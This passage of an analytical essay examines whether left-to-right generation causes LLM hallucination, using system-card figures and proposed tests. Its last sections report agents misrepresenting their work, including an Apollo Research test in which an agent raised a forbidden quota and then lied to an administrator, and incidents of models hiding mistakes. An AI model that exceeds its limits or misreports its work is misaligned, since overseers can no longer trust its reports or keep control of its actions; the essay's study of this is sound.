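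*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) lists some early work on language along these lines. Residual energy-based models rescore complete texts that a left-to-right model has generated. EDLM adds an energy function to a diffusion model. LLM-JEPA trains a model to predict representations as well as the next token, but the model still writes from left to right. None of the three is the planner that LeCun describes, so they provide little evidence about whether such a planner would hallucinate less.

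Blondel and colleagues proved that any energy-based model over texts has an exact left-to-right equivalent, so scoring whole answers adds no knowledge. In theory, it could still make good openings easier to find. It could also help the system decline to answer, because every candidate answer can have a high energy, whereas next-token probabilities always add up to one. For the poet's birthday, the system would have to give all 365 dates a high energy, which requires recognising that the fact is missing. Haiku failed to recognise this in the Karpathy example.

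### What a fair test would need

To test the strong form fairly, researchers would train two models from scratch on the same text, with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. One would write from left to right, and the other could revise any token until the answer was finished. Both would need the same training in when to abstain. The researchers would have to count wrong answers and abstentions separately and compare answers with similar numbers of claims, since Dream's instruction-tuned version reached 95% precision on long answers partly by making a median of two claims.

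The questions should fall into two groups. In the first, the model can reject the false claim when asked about it separately, as GPT-4 did with 13 × 745. In the second, the fact is missing from the training text. The left-to-right explanation predicts a large improvement in the first group, while the theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts almost none in the second. The strong form also requires the first group to make up most of the hallucinations users encounter. The left-to-right model should take the test twice, once answering immediately and once reasoning first. If reasoning first removed the same errors as revision, the cause would be answering too soon, and developers can change that without replacing the architecture.

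DiffusionGemma already allows a cheaper test, because the same parameters can generate text in either order. Researchers could give it the balanced yes-or-no questions described earlier and count the false justifications in each mode.

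## Hallucination rates of released reasoning models

Most leading language models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, so they don't have to commit to an answer in their first word. If answering too early caused most hallucination, these models should make few false claims. Developers report hallucination rates from under 1% to 79% in system cards, their reports on a new model's abilities and safety. Much of that range comes from differences in what they asked the models and how they counted hallucinations.

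### o3's extra answers

The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two new reasoning models with an older one, o1, on two sets of questions meant to draw out hallucinations. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions with short factual answers, and PersonQA covers public facts about people.

| Test | Result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
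| SimpleQA | Hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA | Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |

On questions about people, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, and o4-mini three times as often, though all three reason before answering. OpenAI expected o4-mini's result, because smaller models know less about the world. OpenAI also observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research.

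If the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, then out of 100 PersonQA questions, o1 answers 47 correctly and 16 incorrectly, and leaves 37 unanswered. o3 answers 59 correctly and 33 incorrectly, and leaves 8 unanswered. Compared with o1, o3 attempts 29 more questions, answering 12 more correctly and 17 more incorrectly.

Which model did better depends on the penalty for a false answer. With no penalty, o3 leads by 59 points to 47, but o1 leads by 31 to 26 if each false answer loses a point. The two models tie at a penalty of 12/17 of a point, or about 0.7.

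Left-to-right generation explains little about the errors on PersonQA. The answers are facts about people, and a model that still gives the wrong birthplace after reasoning probably never learned the right one. Left-to-right generation also does not force a model to guess, since o1 generates text this way and seems to have left more than a third of the questions unanswered.

### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

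OpenAI does not state whether its hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. If the rate covers only attempted questions, o3 still gives 12 more correct answers per 100 questions than o1, and about 20 more false ones. The choice of denominator matters more in comparisons of rates from different tests. The table uses the same PersonQA results, again assuming that OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions.

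| False answers as a share of | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Questions attempted | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

o4-mini looks worst if we divide by all questions or by attempts. If we divide by the questions a model failed to answer correctly, o3 looks worst, because it declined fewer of those.

*Behold Mythos!* explains that AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the company Artificial Analysis, measures hallucination by how often a model answers incorrectly instead of refusing or admitting ignorance. The news site Aigazine reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of roughly 50% on this test and a hallucination rate of close to 89%. The 89% applies only to the half of the questions that GPT-5.4 did not get right, so the model gave false answers to about 45% of all the questions and declined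 to answer about 5%.

A model can rank badly on this measure because it answers many questions correctly. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 16 falsely, while model B answers 40 correctly and 24 falsely. A's hallucination rate is 16/20, or 80%, and B's is 24/60, or 40%, although A gave fewer false answers. A similar effect may explain the ranking of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy, 15th for avoiding hallucination, and first on the index that combines the two.

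General rankings further obscure hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the overall index, so a model could lead the index by doing well on the other eight. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index in November 2026, the highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

### Errors in ordinary conversations

Hard quizzes overstate how often users encounter false claims. OpenAI has also tested its models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI model with web access to grade the answers. Aigazine reports results from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2.

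| Model | False claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so the series did not improve steadily. The fall from o3's 33% to 0.8% eight months later also overstates OpenAI's progress. The 33% comes from questions meant to make models fail, while the 0.8% seems to be a rate per individual claim, and most of those claims are probably easy.

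Rates in the response column are higher because a response contains several claims. If errors were independent and all major, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would put a major error in 5.8% of responses when each response had seven or eight claims. Many real responses contain more claims than that, so either the errors cluster in a few responses, as they would if the model knew little about some subjects, or the grader treated many of them as minor.

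OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test, based on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The test counts how many responses contain any error and how many repeat the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The way the conversations were selected may also exaggerate the newer model's advantage. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but never the same ones. On a test made only of the first model's errors, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%. If Sol produced some of the flagged errors, this effect could explain part of Astra's lead.

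Outsiders have little information with which to check the result. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" behind OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark and omitted even the number of test items.

### How readily Claude models answer

Anthropic tests its models on closed-book questions, which they must answer without searching the web, and counts answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was incorrect on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2% in a multilingual test called ECLeKTic. It answered the remaining 32.7% correctly, so about 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. The 12.1% rate is low largely because the model declined to answer more than half of the questions.

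Two later Claude models show the same pattern as o1 and o3. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net accuracy score, which takes incorrect answers into account, was slightly lower.

Other results suggest that models make poor use of what they can tell about their own knowledge. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Left-to-right generation would not have prevented Opus 5 from adding "I think". Anthropic reports, however, that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

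One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to the situation described by the left-to-right explanation, in which a model cannot continue a text truthfully without contradicting it. The test gives the model a question with a false premise. Mythos Preview rejected the premise in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the small model Haiku 4.5. But the false premise comes from the user, and in Tsui's experiments with planted errors, models corrected a user's mistakes much more readily than their own.

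These counts all miss some failures. In an exercise with teams of biologists, Claude Mythos 5.2 cited literature of only shallow relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were, according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A grader checking single facts would find nothing wrong if every cited paper were real and every sentence about it true.

### The same model with more reasoning and less

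Hallucination rates can differ between models for many reasons. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off keeps size and training data constant, so this is the closest thing to a controlled test of whether reasoning before answering prevents hallucination.

In Tsui's work on planted errors, Qwen3-32B recovered from most of the errors in its own reply with reasoning on, and from very few with it off. But it evidently had the knowledge to fix those errors, and when a model lacks the fact, more reasoning can do harm, as it did when gpt-oss-20b tried to recall a date.

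For a current model, the nearest evidence is in the test on flagged conversations. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement over Sol was especially pronounced at very low reasoning settings. If this refers to the gap in percentage points, some simple algebra follows. Write *S* and *A* for the error rates of Sol and Astra. A gap that is larger at low settings means

*S*_low − *A*_low > *S*_high − *A*_high

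and therefore

*S*_low − *S*_high > *A*_low − *A*_high

So extra reasoning reduced Sol's errors more than Astra's (or increased them less). This could be because Astra works out more of its answer internally before writing, or because it has learned more facts and has less need to reason its way to them.

Even a well-controlled comparison of this kind would not isolate the effect of early commitment, because written reasoning also adds computation and can change how often the model declines to answer.

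### False reports by agents on their own work

Scores on closed-book quizzes are a poor guide to how often a model will make false statements when it summarises a document or reports on work it has just done as an agent. The quizzes test what the model has stored, but in these tasks the relevant facts are usually already in its context, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain a false statement.

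OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes an example from tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. An agent was given 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the agent claimed it had stayed within the original limit and invented another reason for its success. Apollo's tests strongly nudge a model towards a goal, so this was not typical use.

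The invented reason resembles GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9677, since in both cases the model was defending something it had already done. But GPT-4 had already written a false answer, which no true reason could support, whereas the agent had not yet told the administrator anything and could have begun by admitting the change.

OpenAI now directly measures how often its models make false reports about their work. One test uses coding tasks selected to elicit false statements about completed actions, checks or access to tools. OpenAI found that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour.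 Since Sol was reasoning at maximum effort, its false reports are unlikely to be caused by a lack of time to think before answering.

The next release partly reversed this progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A news headline described this as "twice as likely to hide coding failures", but *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) points out that the headline does not name the model used for comparison.

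Anthropic's figures show a larger change between two models that both write from left to right. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that the share of dishonest summaries of coding work was 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

False reports also occur outside such tests. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure of six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, and its plan for reporting future incidents. These cases can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

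### Why a lower rate is not a measure of lookahead

A developer may change a model's size, training text, rewards for abstaining and access to tools between releases, and any of these changes can affect the hallucination rate. Both o3 and o4-mini reason before answering, and they came out on the same day, but o3 hallucinated on 51% of SimpleQA questions and o4-mini on 79%.

A new model might give false answers to 10% of questions, down from 20% for the old one. If the new model had learned to decline, its share of unsure answers would rise by ten points. Its share of correct answers would rise instead if it had learned the missing facts, or if better lookahead had prevented openings that led to false endings. Testers therefore cannot distinguish better knowledge from better lookahead by counting correct, incorrect and unsure answers. They could begin to do so by asking the old model about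 each of its false claims separately, as in the snowballing study, since better lookahead is most likely to prevent errors that a model can already recognise.
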